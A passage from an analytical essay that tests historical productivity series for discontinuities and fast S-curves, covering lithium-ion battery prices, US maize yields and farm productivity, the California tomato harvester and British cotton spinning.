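The learning rate was 20% for all cells and 24% for cylindrical ones. Ziegler and Trancik also calculated the rate for every interval of seven years or more up to 2016. Estimates from short intervals varied widely, but the average showed no clear trend as the intervals became more recent. The price tracked cumulative patent filings even more closely than production, falling 40% each time filings doubled. As with most technologies, these correlations don't establish what lowered the price.

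A price per kWh also misses part of the progress, because cells became smaller and lighter for the energy they held. Between 1991 and 2018, the best cells went from about 200 to over 700 watt-hours per litre, and from about 80 to over 250 watt-hours per kilogram. To count this, Ziegler and Trancik multiply the price by the space that a kWh takes up:

$$\text{price per unit of service} = \frac{\text{price}}{\text{kWh}} \times \frac{\text{litres}}{\text{kWh}}.$$

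Density grew by about 4.8% a year, so adjusting for it turns a yearly price decline of 13.1% into one of $1 - 0.869/1.048$, or 17.1%. The same adjustment raises the learning rate for all cells from 20% to 27%.

The formula gives a doubling of density the same weight as a halving of price. Ziegler and Trancik chose equal weights because they lacked survey data on what buyers want. These weights are plausible for a phone, but someone who puts batteries in a shipping container next to a solar farm has plenty of space, so 13% is a better estimate for that buyer. The density series also follows roughly the top 2% of cells each year, while the prices are averages, so the 17% is too high if ordinary cells improved more slowly than the best ones.

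### What made the cells cheaper

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, looked for the causes of the cost decline by breaking down the cost of the 18650, a standard cylindrical cell slightly larger than an AA battery. They studied versions designed to hold as much energy as possible. From the price and quantity of each component, they estimated that these cells cost $810 per kWh to make in 1995–2000 and $210 in 2010–2015.

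Many factors changed between the two periods, and their effects multiply rather than add. The study therefore divides the change in each cost among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's change. For example, if spending on a material falls from $100 to $25 because its price and the quantity used both halved, each halving gets credit for half of the $75 drop.

| Change between the late 1990s and early 2010s | Share of the cost decline |
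|---|---|
| More charge in the same volume | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Other cheaper materials and parts | 21% |
| Lower labour, energy, equipment and other plant costs | 14% |
| Fuller use of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
| Less waste in production | 2% |
| More electrode foil per cell | −2.5% |

The largest item is a gain in performance that also lowers cost. The charge an 18650 cell's cathode could hold rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours. Each cell still needed one metal can and one pass through the factory, so these costs were spread over almost twice as much energy.

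Ziegler and colleagues then sorted the changes by the kind of effort behind them. Public and private research and development accounted for most of the decline (at least 50%, according to pv magazine's *Behind the price drops in lithium-ion batteries*, 2021). Most of this contribution came from chemistry and materials science. Economies of scale contributed less. A typical plant grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year, which accounts for only 7.6% of the decline in the central estimate. Plant costs are the least certain part of the analysis, since their 14% share could be anything from 1% to 26%.

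Much of the research took place after the cells were on the market. MIT News quotes one of the researchers as saying the improvement came from many people's efforts, "not from the work of only a few individuals". As with chips, many sources of improvement probably helped keep the curve smooth. But comparing two periods can't show how evenly the gains arrived between them.

### Pack prices since 2010

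Since 2010, the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) has tracked the price of complete packs.

| Year | Average pack price per kWh | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $1,474 | |
| 2022 | $151 | +7% |
| 2023 | $139 | −8% (not adjusted for inflation) |
| 2024 | $115 | −17% (not adjusted for inflation) |
| 2025 | $108 | −8% |
| 2026 | $117 | +5% |

The prices come from different editions of the survey, each in the dollars of its own year, except the 2010 price, which is in 2025 dollars. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) puts the 2025 price of $108 at about $111 in 2026 dollars, so the rise to $117 is only 5%.

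From 2010 to 2025, pack prices fell by 93%, or 16% a year. Pack prices may have fallen faster than cell prices partly because pack designs became simpler. BloombergNEF reported in 2023 that cells made up 78% of a pack's price, compared with a traditional 70%. That shift alone lowers the price of a pack by about 10% relative to the price of its cells.

The first increase came in 2022. Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time* attributes it to more expensive materials and components, pandemic logistics and inflation. The second, in 2026, had more varied causes. *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026) lists American tariffs, a new Chinese consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries, lower Chinese export-tax rebates and very strong demand for grid storage. Prices rose by 16% in North America and fell by 4% in Europe, which changes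 in how well factories make batteries can't easily explain. Lithium also became more expensive, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) notes that at the start of 2026 it still cost around 70% less than at its 2022 peak.

### The 45% fall in storage packs

The sharpest movement in the recent data is in packs for stationary storage, which stay in one place and mostly serve the grid. According to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), their average price fell by 45% in 2025 alone, to $70. At the long-run rate of 16% a year, such a fall takes

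$$\frac{\ln 0.55}{\ln 0.84} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}.$$

It took one year, so storage packs ended 2025 about 2.4 years ahead of trend. That lead is far below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

This compares one segment, storage, with the trend for all packs rather than with its own. Complete storage systems, which contain more than batteries, had already become 40% cheaper in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*. At that rate, a 45% fall would take only 1.2 years. One year is a short baseline, but it suggests that the 2025 fall continued an earlier decline.

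Some of the 45% fall may reflect the switch to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a cathode material without nickel or cobalt, rather than technical progress, but the switch can't explain all of it. In 2025, LFP packs cost $81 on average and packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt cost $128. If every storage project had switched to LFP within the year, the price would have fallen by only 37%, and the actual effect was smaller because many projects already used LFP. Among LFP packs alone, the price fell by about 16%, from $97 in 2024 to $81 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Batteries come into focus in this electricity and energy roller-coaster*.

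Overcapacity probably mattered more. McKerracher, in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, estimates that China produced 557 gigawatt-hours of cells for stationary storage in 2025, more than twice what the world installed. Makers of electric-car packs faced less of the resulting competition, and their prices fell only 1%. The lowest prices in the survey were $36 for a cell and $50 for a pack, both for storage, and McKerracher says that similar lows had appeared the year before. The lowest price therefore hardly moved while the average fell towards it, which looks more like existing low prices becoming common than a burst of invention.

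McKerracher himself warns against attributing each year's price fall to shrinking margins. He says margins dipped only slightly in the first half of 2025 and real innovation continued. His warning is fair for the 93% decline since 2010, but it concerns batteries in general, and storage had by far the worst glut. Storage also made some technical gains. *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply*, from Energy-Storage.News, reports that systems built from units of at least 4 megawatt-hours cost 39% less than those built from units of 2 to 4 megawatt-hours.

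In 2026 the price of storage packs rose again by 23%, to $89. Chinese demand had exceeded expectations and LFP cells were in short supply. Higher production costs explain some of the rebound. pv magazine's *The battery cost disconnect* (2026) reports that the price of lithium carbonate more than doubled in six months, which raised the cost of LFP cells by 15% to 30%. Over the two years, storage packs became 32% cheaper, or 18% a year. That leaves them about 0.2 years ahead of the long-run trend, so nearly all of the lead from 2025 disappeared within a year.

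### Lithium-ion and the cells before it

A new chemistry seems more likely than a price war to cause a jump. When lithium-ion cells appeared in 1991, portable electronics ran largely on nickel-based cells. The first lithium-ion cells stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and specific energy then grew by about 4.3% a year. At that rate, to get ten years ahead of trend in a single year, cells would have to make 11 years of progress, a factor of 1.6. The older cells would therefore need to have stored less than about 50 watt-hours per kilogram. If nickel cells had been improving by only 2% a year, the threshold would be 64.

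Handbook values for nickel–cadmium cells are very roughly 40 to 60 watt-hours per kilogram. A moderate discontinuity in energy per kilogram is therefore possible, depending on which cells and which earlier trend we choose. A jump of 100 years' progress is not possible, because even if the earlier trend was 2% a year, the older cells would need to have stored only about 11 watt-hours per kilogram.

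Cylindrical lithium-ion cells sold for about $990 per kWh in 2000. Projecting the 13% annual decline back to 1991 gives about $3,500, and the true price was probably higher, because prices fell unusually fast in the late 1990s. Early buyers were paying for low weight and small size. Ziegler and Trancik compare lithium-ion with an earlier estimate, based mainly on lead-acid batteries, that the cost of energy storage in general fell by only 3.1% a year.

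When a new technology starts out expensive but gets cheaper faster than the old one, the lowest available price eventually falls faster, but it doesn't jump. Suppose an old battery costs $200 per kWh and gets 3% cheaper each year, while a new one starts at $3,500 and gets 13% cheaper each year. The new battery becomes cheaper than the old one after about 26 years, when both cost around $90. A buyer who always picks the cheapest battery sees prices fall by 3% a year until then and by 13% a year afterwards. If lithium-ion was a discontinuity, it was one in weight, while its effect on cost was to change the rate of decline.

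### Whether any stretch is a fast S-curve

The long series clearly fails the test, as cell prices fell 13% a year and pack prices fell 16% a year in a later, overlapping period. Within the long series, the late 1990s come closest to passing. Ziegler and colleagues give an average price for cylindrical cells of $2,140 per kWh for 1995–2000, about $990 for 2000 and an average of $260 for 2010–2015. If prices fell at a steady rate within each stretch, they fell about 23% a year in the late 1990s and 10% a year afterwards. The ratio between these rates is 2.3, or 2.7 if measured in kWh per dollar, and the test requires three. The early price data are also sparse, and some series hardly fell around 1995.

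In Japanese government statistics, the price of cells for cars fell much faster between 2012 and 2015 than most other series did, and more gradually after that. The statistics only began to separate car cells from others in 2012, so there is no earlier rate to compare with.

Whether storage packs in 2025 meet the threshold depends on how we express the rate. Their price fell 45%, which is 2.8 times the long-run rate of 16% and just short of the threshold. In kWh per dollar, the gain was 82% compared with the usual 19%, which is well over the threshold, but kWh per dollar fell the following year. The main cause of the 2025 price drop was probably a glut that pushed prices down faster than costs, so it is weak evidence of a burst in productivity, even though the rates alone could pass as a fast S-curve.

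It is too early to say whether a plateau has begun. Between 2024 and 2026, the average pack became only about 3% cheaper, and packs for electric cars didn't get cheaper at all. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BNEF's battery supply chain research, told Kothari that steep drops are typical of young industries and that she now expects more gradual declines. But the price increase in 2022 also looked like the end of the trend, and in 2024 pack prices had their biggest yearly fall since 2017.

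BNEF's forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2020 it predicted a price of $101 for 2023, but the actual price was $139. For 2026 it expected $105, according to Révolution Énergétique's *Les batteries au lithium n'ont jamais été aussi peu chères*. The solar forecasts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* were too pessimistic.

### Prices and adoption

In Ziegler and Trancik's data, the yearly market for lithium-ion cells, measured in energy capacity, grew almost a millionfold after 1991, while the price fell by a factor of about 30. The market grew more than tenfold in the first year. Growth stayed rapid until 1996 and was slower after that.

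A steadily falling price can cause a sudden change in sales when it drops below the price of an alternative. According to The Straits Times, LFP packs cost $120 per kWh at the end of 2021, when petrol cars were still the cheapest to buy everywhere in the world. At $81 per kWh, a 60 kWh pack costs $2,340 less than it did then. That is a modest saving on a whole car, but it can determine which of two similar models is cheaper. Electric cars are now far cheaper than petrol cars in China and cost about the same in Thailand and Australia. Electric cars can reach price parity for many of a country's buyers within the same few years, even though battery prices have followed their usual trend.

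In grid storage, adoption has grown even as prices rose. *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (Colthorpe, 2026) reports BNEF's forecast of 45% growth in a year when storage packs became 23% more expensive. Cells and modules make up only 25% to 45% of what a large storage project costs to build, so a 23% increase in their price adds roughly 6% to 10% to the total. Developers kept buying, and their demand was one reason the price rose.

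## Agriculture: yields, labour and total productivity

Farm records go back much further than those for batteries or chips. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has national maize yields for every year since 1866, when farmers ploughed with horses and saved their own seed. Yield, or output per acre, measures how productive the land is. It doesn't account for the labour, machines and fertiliser used, which followed rather different curves.

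### Seventy flat years, then a lasting rise

American farmers measure maize in bushels of about 25 kilograms. Our World in Data's *Corn yields* (2026) gives the USDA series, which runs to 2025, in tonnes per hectare. One bushel per acre is about 0.063 tonnes per hectare.

US corn yielded 24.3 bushels per acre in 1866, the first year in the series, and averaged 25.9 from 1866 to 1879, according to FRED's *Corn Crop, Yield Per Acre for United States* (2012). Western Ag Network's *Rising U.S. Corn Yields Boost Production Without Additional Farm Acres* (2023) reports an average of 24.2 for the 1930s. Drought held yields down in that decade, but they had still not risen in about 70 years.

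Then yields started to rise. Purdue Extension's *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.* reports a gain of about 0.8 bushels a year from 1937 to 1955. Since the mid-1950s the gain has been 1.9 bushels a year, and by 2024 the average yield had passed 179 bushels, according to Decision Innovation's *A Historical Look Back and a Peek into the Crystal Ball*. The table starts from 26 bushels in 1937, follows these two trend lines and ends with the actual yield for 2024.

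| Period | Bushels per acre gained each year | Yearly percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1866–1937 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 1937–1955 | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| 1955–1975 | 1.9 | 3.4% |
| 1975–2024 | 1.9 | 1.7% |

Maize yields do not fit a fast S-curve because their growth did not slow soon enough. Growth peaked at 4.7% around 1955 and didn't fall to a third of that until the late 1990s. Yields have risen at a constant rate in bushels for 70 years, so the percentage rate fell only because yields grew larger. Philippon found the same linear pattern in national productivity. The slope changed twice in the record, in the late 1930s and the mid-1950s.

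The biggest step is harder to measure in years of earlier progress. Yields had not been growing before 1937, so any gain equals an infinite number of years at the earlier rate. The rate of 0.8 bushels a year gives a usable baseline, but the weather then produces false jumps. In FRED's figures, the yield rose from 28.4 bushels in 1947 to 42.8 in 1948. That is 18 years of progress in one year, or 17 years ahead of trend, which is enough for a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' threshold. By 1951 the yield had fallen to 36.2 bushels. Farmers had had a bad year followed by a very good one, and the average yield from 1947 to 1951, 36.7 bushels, is close to the trend line.

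### Hybrid seed

Purdue Extension attributes the rise after 1937 to hybrid seed. Wind pollinates maize, so every plant in a traditional field was a more or less random cross. In the early twentieth century, breeders found that inbreeding plants for several generations weakened them, but crossing two of these inbred lines produced offspring that yielded more than the old varieties. A double cross, which combines four inbred lines, made the seed cheap enough to sell. The extra vigour fades in the next generation, so farmers have to buy new seed every year, which gave seed companies a steady income to fund more breeding.

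Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why farmers in some states switched to hybrid maize so much sooner than farmers in others. For each state he fitted a logistic curve to the share of maize land planted with hybrids. With a slope of $b$, adoption takes $4.4/b$ years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In Iowa $b$ was about 1, so the climb took a little over four years, starting around 1936. In Alabama $b$ was about half as large, so the climb took more than eight years, and it began about 12 years later.

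Griliches explained these differences mainly by profit. Hybrid maize was a method of breeding more than a single invention, and breeders had to apply it afresh in each region to get plants that suited the local climate. They and the seed companies went first to places like Iowa, where dense maize farming promised large sales for each new hybrid and low marketing costs. Farmers' profits helped to explain the slopes and ceilings. A 20% gain is worth 12 bushels per acre to a farmer who gets 60 bushels, but only four to one who gets 20, although hybrid seed costs them about the same. The weather probably helped as well, since hybrids survived the dry summers of 1934 and 1936 better than the old varieties.

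Nationally, hybrids went from 0.1% of the crop in 1933 to half within ten years and more than 90% by 1956, according to AgProud's *Historic agricultural data now online*. A logistic curve through the first two figures would have reached 99.9% by 1953. The national curve had a much longer tail because it combined states that had started at different times.

Such fast adoption raised the average yield only slowly because the new seed wasn't much better. Early hybrids probably yielded 15% to 20% more than the varieties they replaced. Even at the higher figure, going from zero to 50% adoption in ten years adds only 10% to the national yield, or about 1% a year. In Iowa, the climb from 10% to 90% adds 3.7% a year for four years, which is hard to see when weather can change the yield by half from one year to the next. A complete national switch to these first hybrids would have added about five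 bushels per acre. Yields rose by about 14 bushels between 1937 and 1955, so most of the gain must have come from other sources.

### Nitrogen, crowding and better hybrids

Some of the increase in maize yields came from replacing early hybrids with better ones, and some from fertiliser. Equipment for applying anhydrous ammonia, a concentrated nitrogen fertiliser, appeared in the 1930s, but maize growers did not use it widely until the late 1950s, as Pioneer's *A Century of Progress in Corn Production* explains. The yield trend steepened at about that time.

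Pioneer's *Corn Yield Gains Due to Genetic and Management Improvements* also attributes higher yields to better weed control, improved drainage and narrower rows. Farmers planted very roughly 10,000 to 12,000 maize plants per acre in the 1930s and now plant more than 30,000. Denser planting, new varieties and nitrogen fertiliser depended on one another. Older varieties tended to fall over or produce barren stalks when crowded, and a crowded field needs more nitrogen than most soils can supply. Machines mattered less for yield, though they let farmers plant evenly and finish their work in the few weeks when the weather was right.

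The seed company Pioneer has tried to isolate the contribution of breeding by planting popular hybrids from 1930 to 2011 side by side. The hybrids get the same soil, fertiliser and weather, so any difference in yield must be genetic. Estimates from such trials usually put breeding's share of the total gain at half or more. The effects of breeding and farming practice can't be fully separated, because modern hybrids owe part of their advantage to the crowded, well-fertilised fields for which breeders selected them.

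In the mid-1990s, seed companies began to sell maize genetically engineered to resist insects or tolerate weedkiller. Purdue Extension finds little or no sign that this changed the yield trend of 1.9 bushels a year, because these traits protect a plant's yield potential but don't raise it. An important new technology can arrive without visibly changing the yield trend. As with chips, the steady trend depended on research effort that grew much faster than yields.

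### Wheat in India

Fast adoption had a larger effect on yields in the Green Revolution, the spread of new wheat and rice varieties through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. Norman Borlaug's team in Mexico had bred wheat with short, stiff stems. Heavy fertiliser use made the heads of traditional wheat so heavy that the plants fell over, while the short plants stayed upright. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and five years later the new varieties covered about a third of its wheat land.

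According to Indian government figures, wheat yields were about 0.66 tonnes per hectare in 1950–51, 0.85 in 1960–61, 1.31 in 1970–71, 1.63 in 1980–81 and 2.28 in 1990–91. Yields therefore grew 2.5% a year in the 1950s, 4.4% in the 1960s, 2.2% in the 1970s and 3.4% in the 1980s. Growth in the 1960s was about twice as fast as in the decades on either side, which is too small a difference for a fast S-curve, and no plateau followed. A shorter window starting with the droughts of 1965–67 would show a much sharper rise and might well qualify as one, but part of that rise was only recovery from two terrible harvests.

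### Hours of work

Labour productivity in maize began to improve long before yields did. The table uses USDA estimates of the hours of farm work needed to produce 100 bushels, which are approximate, especially for the nineteenth century.

| Period | Hours per 100 bushels | Yearly fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 344 | |
| 1880 | 180 | 0.8% |
| 1900 | 147 | 1% |
| 1935–39 | 108 | 0.8% |
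| 1945–49 | 53 | 7% |
| 1955–59 | 20 | 9% |
| 1965–69 | 7 | 10% |
| 1975–79 | 4 | 5% |

Until the late 1930s, the gains came entirely from working each acre faster, with better ploughs, planters and cultivators, and later with tractors. Between the late 1930s and the late 1950s, the hours spent on each acre fell from about 28 to about 10, while the yield per acre nearly doubled. Tractors had almost completely replaced draft animals by 1960.

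This is a much bigger change of slope than the one in yields. The rate of improvement rose about tenfold, but it stayed high for three decades and then fell only by about half, so the series fails the test on both the length of the burst and the rate afterwards. It resembles computing after 1944 more than an S-curve.

The table leaves out the hours of the people who make the tractors, diesel and ammonia, but total factor productivity counts purchases of these goods as inputs.

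### Total factor productivity since 1948

USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, updated in June 2026, covers all American farming from 1948 to 2023. Output roughly tripled while combined inputs grew by only 0.12% a year, so total factor productivity accounts for nearly all of the growth in output. Labour fell by 76% and land by 28%, while purchased inputs such as fertiliser, energy and feed roughly doubled.

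The USDA divides the record at business-cycle peaks. In the table, growth in output per unit of labour is output growth minus labour growth.

| Period | Total factor productivity, yearly growth | Output per unit of labour, yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1953 | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| 1953–1957 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| 1957–1960 | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 1960–1969 | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 1969–1973 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 1973–1979 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
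| 1979–1981 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 1981–1990 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.5% | −0.9% |
| 2019–2023 | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Neither column contains a fast S-curve. Total factor productivity grew at least four times as fast in 1957–1960 and 1979–1981 as in the period before each, but only about twice as fast as in the period after. Both bursts were very short, and the USDA warns that weather, pests and temporary changes in input use can move the figures considerably over a few years. It expects growth to return in the long run to a trend that depends mainly on research and development.

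Whether that trend has slowed depends heavily on the end date. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.6% a year from 1948 to 2000 and by less than 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2019. *U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* (Wang, Heisey and colleagues, 2015) found no evidence of a long-run slowdown in data up to 2011. Slow growth from 2011 to 2019 made that conclusion look doubtful, but fast growth over the next four years made it look more plausible again.

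Productivity has grown by an average of 0.9% a year since 2000, including the rebound. In absolute terms, growth has hardly slowed. With 1948 set to 1, productivity rose by about 0.026 a year before 2000 and by about 0.024 a year after it. Absolute gains were only about 0.011 a year from 2000 to 2019, so the weakness in that period wasn't an artefact of percentages. But four years are too few to tell whether the trend has recovered or farmers just had several good years after a poor period.

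### The California tomato harvester

National averages can hide a burst of productivity growth in a single crop or task. The strongest candidate in farming is the harvest of California's processing tomatoes, which canneries turn into ketchup and paste. People picked all of them by hand until the early 1960s, but by 1970 machines harvested the whole crop.

A hand crew went through a tomato field three to six times, picking only the ripe fruit, while the mechanical harvester went through once. It cut the plants at ground level and shook the tomatoes off the vines onto a belt, where about a dozen people riding on the machine removed green fruit and clods of dirt. Ordinary tomatoes could not survive this, and most of the fruit on an ordinary plant would not have been ripe on the day of harvest. At the University of California, the plant breeder Jack Hanna therefore developed a tougher tomato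 that ripened all at once and came off the vine easily, while the engineer Coby Lorenzen worked on the machine.

Brandt and French (1981), in *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments*, give the adoption rate and the harvest labour for each year.

| Year | Share harvested by machine | Harvest hours per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0% | 7.6 |
| 1961 | 0.5% | 7.9 |
| 1962 | 1.3% | 6.25 |
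| 1963 | 1.3% | 6.25 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 6.3 |
| 1965 | 20% | 5.4 |
| 1966 | 70% | 4.6 |
| 1967 | 80% | 3.9 |
| 1968 | 92% | 3.0 |
| 1969 | 98% | 2.7 |
| 1970 | 100% | 2.3 |
| 1975 | 100% | 1.75 |
| 1979 | 100% | 1.8 |

Hours per ton fell by 4.6% a year from 1960 to 1964, 15.5% a year from 1964 to 1970, and 2.7% a year from 1970 to 1979. The decline from 1964 to 1970 was 3.4 times as fast as in the period before it and nearly six times as fast as in the period after, so this series meets the test for a fast S-curve.

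It contains no large jump, though. The largest single-year fall in hours after adoption took off was 23%, between 1967 and 1968, which put hours less than five years ahead of the earlier trend. Someone with only the 1964 and 1970 figures would see a 63% drop and put hours about 15 years ahead of that trend.

Hours per ton fell more smoothly than adoption rose. In 1966 the machines' share rose from 20% to 70%, but hours per ton fell by only 15%. If hand picking still took 6.3 hours per ton, the average of 4.6 implies that the machines needed about 3.9 that year. By 1970 they needed 2.3. Early machines were clumsy and the tomatoes were not yet good enough for machine picking, so the curve reflects both the spread of the technology and its improvement while growers were switching to it.

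The labour hours are uncertain, partly because Brandt and French derived them from numbers of workers by assuming a 50-hour week. *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman 2012) gives 5.3 hours per ton by hand and 2.9 with the early machines, a fall of only 45%. A good hand picker in 1965 picked about 0.19 tons an hour, which is also 5.3 hours per ton, so Huffman's figure may describe good pickers and the higher figure may describe whole crews.

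### How much of the burst survives a wider view

Brandt and French estimate the labour for growing tomato plants, hauling the fruit and running the canneries, as well as for picking. Combining their estimates with the yields in Runsten and LeVeen's *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (1981) gives the following yearly falls in labour per ton.

| Labour counted | 1960–1964 | 1964–1970 | 1970–1976 |
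|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest only | 4.6% | 15.5% | 2.7% |
| Growing, harvest and hauling | 4.9% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| The same plus canneries | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

With growing and hauling included, the burst is only 2.3 times as fast as the period before it, and with the canneries only about twice as fast, so both wider measures fail. The first would pass if the record started in 1962, because its failure depends on a sudden fall in hand-picking hours between 1961 and 1962, when fuller fields may have made picking quicker. The cannery figures are crude, because Brandt and French assume the same hours per ton in every year.

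Costs fell much less than hours. Picking made up perhaps half the cost of growing tomatoes by hand, and growers now had to pay for the machines too. Brandt and French estimated that an acre of tomatoes cost 21% more in 1969 with hand picking than with machines. In Runsten and LeVeen's data, a grower's real cost per ton rose for four years, fell by 18% from 1964 to 1970, or 3.3% a year, and then stayed flat until 1975. This fall also technically passes the test, because the earlier rate of improvement was zero or less and any improvement is more than three times that. But a one-off saving of 18% is too modest to count as a revolution in cost.

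Prices would have been a poor guide to any of this. The real farm price of a ton of tomatoes fell by 20% from 1964 to 1970, but by 1975 it was 27% higher than in 1964. A handful of canning companies also had enough market power to hold the price down. Kim, Schaible and colleagues estimate in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting* that growers would have received about $52 a ton in a competitive market in 1977, compared with the actual $32.

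### Why it happened in 1965

The timing depended more on the supply of labour than on a sudden engineering breakthrough. Hanna had been working on his tomato since the 1940s, and Lorenzen's group had a prototype in the field by 1959. The Henry Ford museum's *Contradictory Impacts* counts 25 machines in 1961. Growers had little reason to buy them while they could hire braceros, Mexican workers who came for the season under an agreement between the US and Mexican governments. In the programme's last years, braceros made up 80% to 90% of the peak tomato harvest workforce.

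Congress let the programme end after 1964. Farm wages for the tomato harvest rose 26% in a year, and growers expected strikes. According to Huffman, manufacturers sold 75 harvesters in 1964 and 250 in 1965. Each could harvest about 100 acres a season, so together they could handle roughly a quarter of the crop, close to the 20% that machines harvested in 1965. The canneries also had to agree, because their contracts specified the type of seed and they needed new equipment to receive tomatoes in bulk.

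Economists usually describe this as induced innovation, in which scarce labour raises wages and high wages make machines worth buying. Runsten and LeVeen think this account overlooks the conflict between growers and workers. They argue that labour was scarce only at the low wages and poor conditions growers offered, and that growers mechanised to keep control of the workforce once the government stopped supplying it. Both accounts identify the same trigger for the burst, and in both it depended on a machine that was nearly ready.

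Growers of other crops lost their braceros at the same time without a comparable burst of mechanisation. Lettuce and lemon growers reorganised their crews, strawberry growers turned to sharecropping, and white asparagus largely disappeared from California. Sugar beet growers extended mechanisation that was already under way. A labour supply shock was evidently not enough by itself to produce a fast S-curve.

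Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared the savings from the harvester with the cost of developing it and put the gross social return on the research at about 1,000%. They calculated that the return would have stayed highly favourable even if the displaced pickers had been compensated for their lost wages. The pickers received no compensation because they had no organisation to demand it.

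The levelling off after 1970 did not last. In the mid-1970s, manufacturers began fitting harvesters with electronic sensors that detect unripe tomatoes by colour and blow them off the belt with air jets. Brandt and French left these machines out of their estimates of hours, so their figures understate the decline in the late 1970s. Harvesters with the sensors needed only two to four people to sort the fruit, and by 1990 the harvest took 0.4 hours per ton, according to the California Department of Food and Agriculture. From 1964 to 1990, harvest labour per ton fell by an average of about 10% a year, in two large steps separated by a pause of a few years.

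## Manufacturing: cotton spinning, cars and wartime ships

The tomato harvester cut the labour in one farm task by 63% in six years. The labour needed to spin a given amount of cotton in Britain fell much further between the 1760s and the 1830s. This was probably the largest early rise in output per worker in any industry. Spinners draw out loose cotton fibres and twist them into yarn, which weavers make into cloth. A spinner with a hand wheel made one thread at a time on a single spindle. James Hargreaves's jenny and Richard Arkwright's water-frame, both from the 1760s, and Samuel Crompton's mule, from about 1779, let one person work many spindles at once.

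### Hours of work in fine yarn

The best-known figures give the hours of work needed to turn 100 pounds of cotton into very fine yarn. They come from Harold Catling's study of the spinning mule. Stanley Chapman used them in his history of the cotton industry, and Munro (2012) reproduces them in *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods*.

| Stage | Hours per 100 pounds | Yearly fall since the row above |
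|---|---|---|
| Indian hand spinners, 18th century | 50,000 | |
| Crompton's first mule, 1779 | 2,000 | one step of 96% |
| Mule with 100 spindles, 1798 | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Water-powered mule, 1800 | 300 | 45% |
| Roberts's self-acting mule, 1825 | 135 | 3.1% |
| Machines of 1972 | 40 | 0.8% |

The dates 1798 and 1800, which produce a fast S-curve with rates of 3.6%, 45% and 3.1%, are almost certainly wrong. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) uses 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery and finds that the average mule on sale in the late 1780s had about 100 spindles. By the mid-1790s, mill owners were using power for some of the mule's movements. Moving the 100-spindle mule to 1788 and the powered mule to 1795 changes the three rates to 7%, 16% and 3%. The middle rate is then only about twice the one before it, so the series fails the test.

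The 25-fold step in 1779 counts as a large discontinuity in the labour needed for fine yarn, regardless of the exact dates. Even if hand spinners had been getting 3% faster every year, which is far too generous, they would have needed more than a century to improve that much. However, Maw and colleagues point out that nobody in Britain spun yarn this fine before the mule. Catling had to compare a British machine with Indian hand spinners, so his figure reflects the arrival of a new British product more than a change in the work British spinners had been doing.

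### Ordinary yarn

The first step was much smaller for ordinary yarn. Maw and colleagues estimate how many hanks (lengths of 840 yards) each worker spun in a day.

| Machine | Hanks per worker per day | Compared with the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 8 | 1 |
| Jenny, 1770s | 26 | 3.2 |
| Water-frame, 1770s | 51 | 6.4 |
| Mule, 1770s | 40 | 5 |
| Mule, 1790s | 141 | 18 |
| Power-assisted mule, early 1830s | 828 | 104 |

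Each spindle on the new machines produced at most a quarter of what a wheel did, so some historians were wrong to assume that a jenny with 80 spindles did the work of 80 wheels. Output per spindle was lower partly because the water-frame and the mule made finer yarn, and partly because machines broke more threads than human fingers did, and someone had to stop and repair them. Arkwright expected in 1772 that each of his workers would soon spin a thousand hanks a day, but no factory reached that rate until well into the nineteenth century.

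If we date the wheel to 1765 and the mules to 1779, 1795 and 1832, output per worker grew by about 12% a year until 1779, 8% until 1795 and 5% until 1832. By about 1910 it had risen almost fourfold again, or less than 2% a year. Growth therefore started abruptly but slowed over more than a century, and it didn't fall to a third of its peak rate soon enough to pass the test.

There was probably still a jump at the start. A 6.4-fold increase puts the water-frame at least 100 years ahead of trend if hand spinners had been improving by less than about 1.9% a year. No one has measured that earlier trend, but it was probably close to zero.

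The later gains came from many small changes. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, spindles per mule rose 76% on average, mules per worker rose 39%, and yarn per spindle rose 140%, mostly because the spindles turned faster. Together, these changes raised output per worker almost sixfold, slightly more than the invention of the mule had done. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, a study of the business records of 14 firms from 1780 to 1860, finds the fastest growth among mule spinners between 1790 and 1815. Growth slowed for the power-assisted mule from the 1830s and picked up again with the self-acting mule, which needed less skill and strength to operate. These gains again form a stack of S-curves, but the steps are much less regular than in semiconductors.

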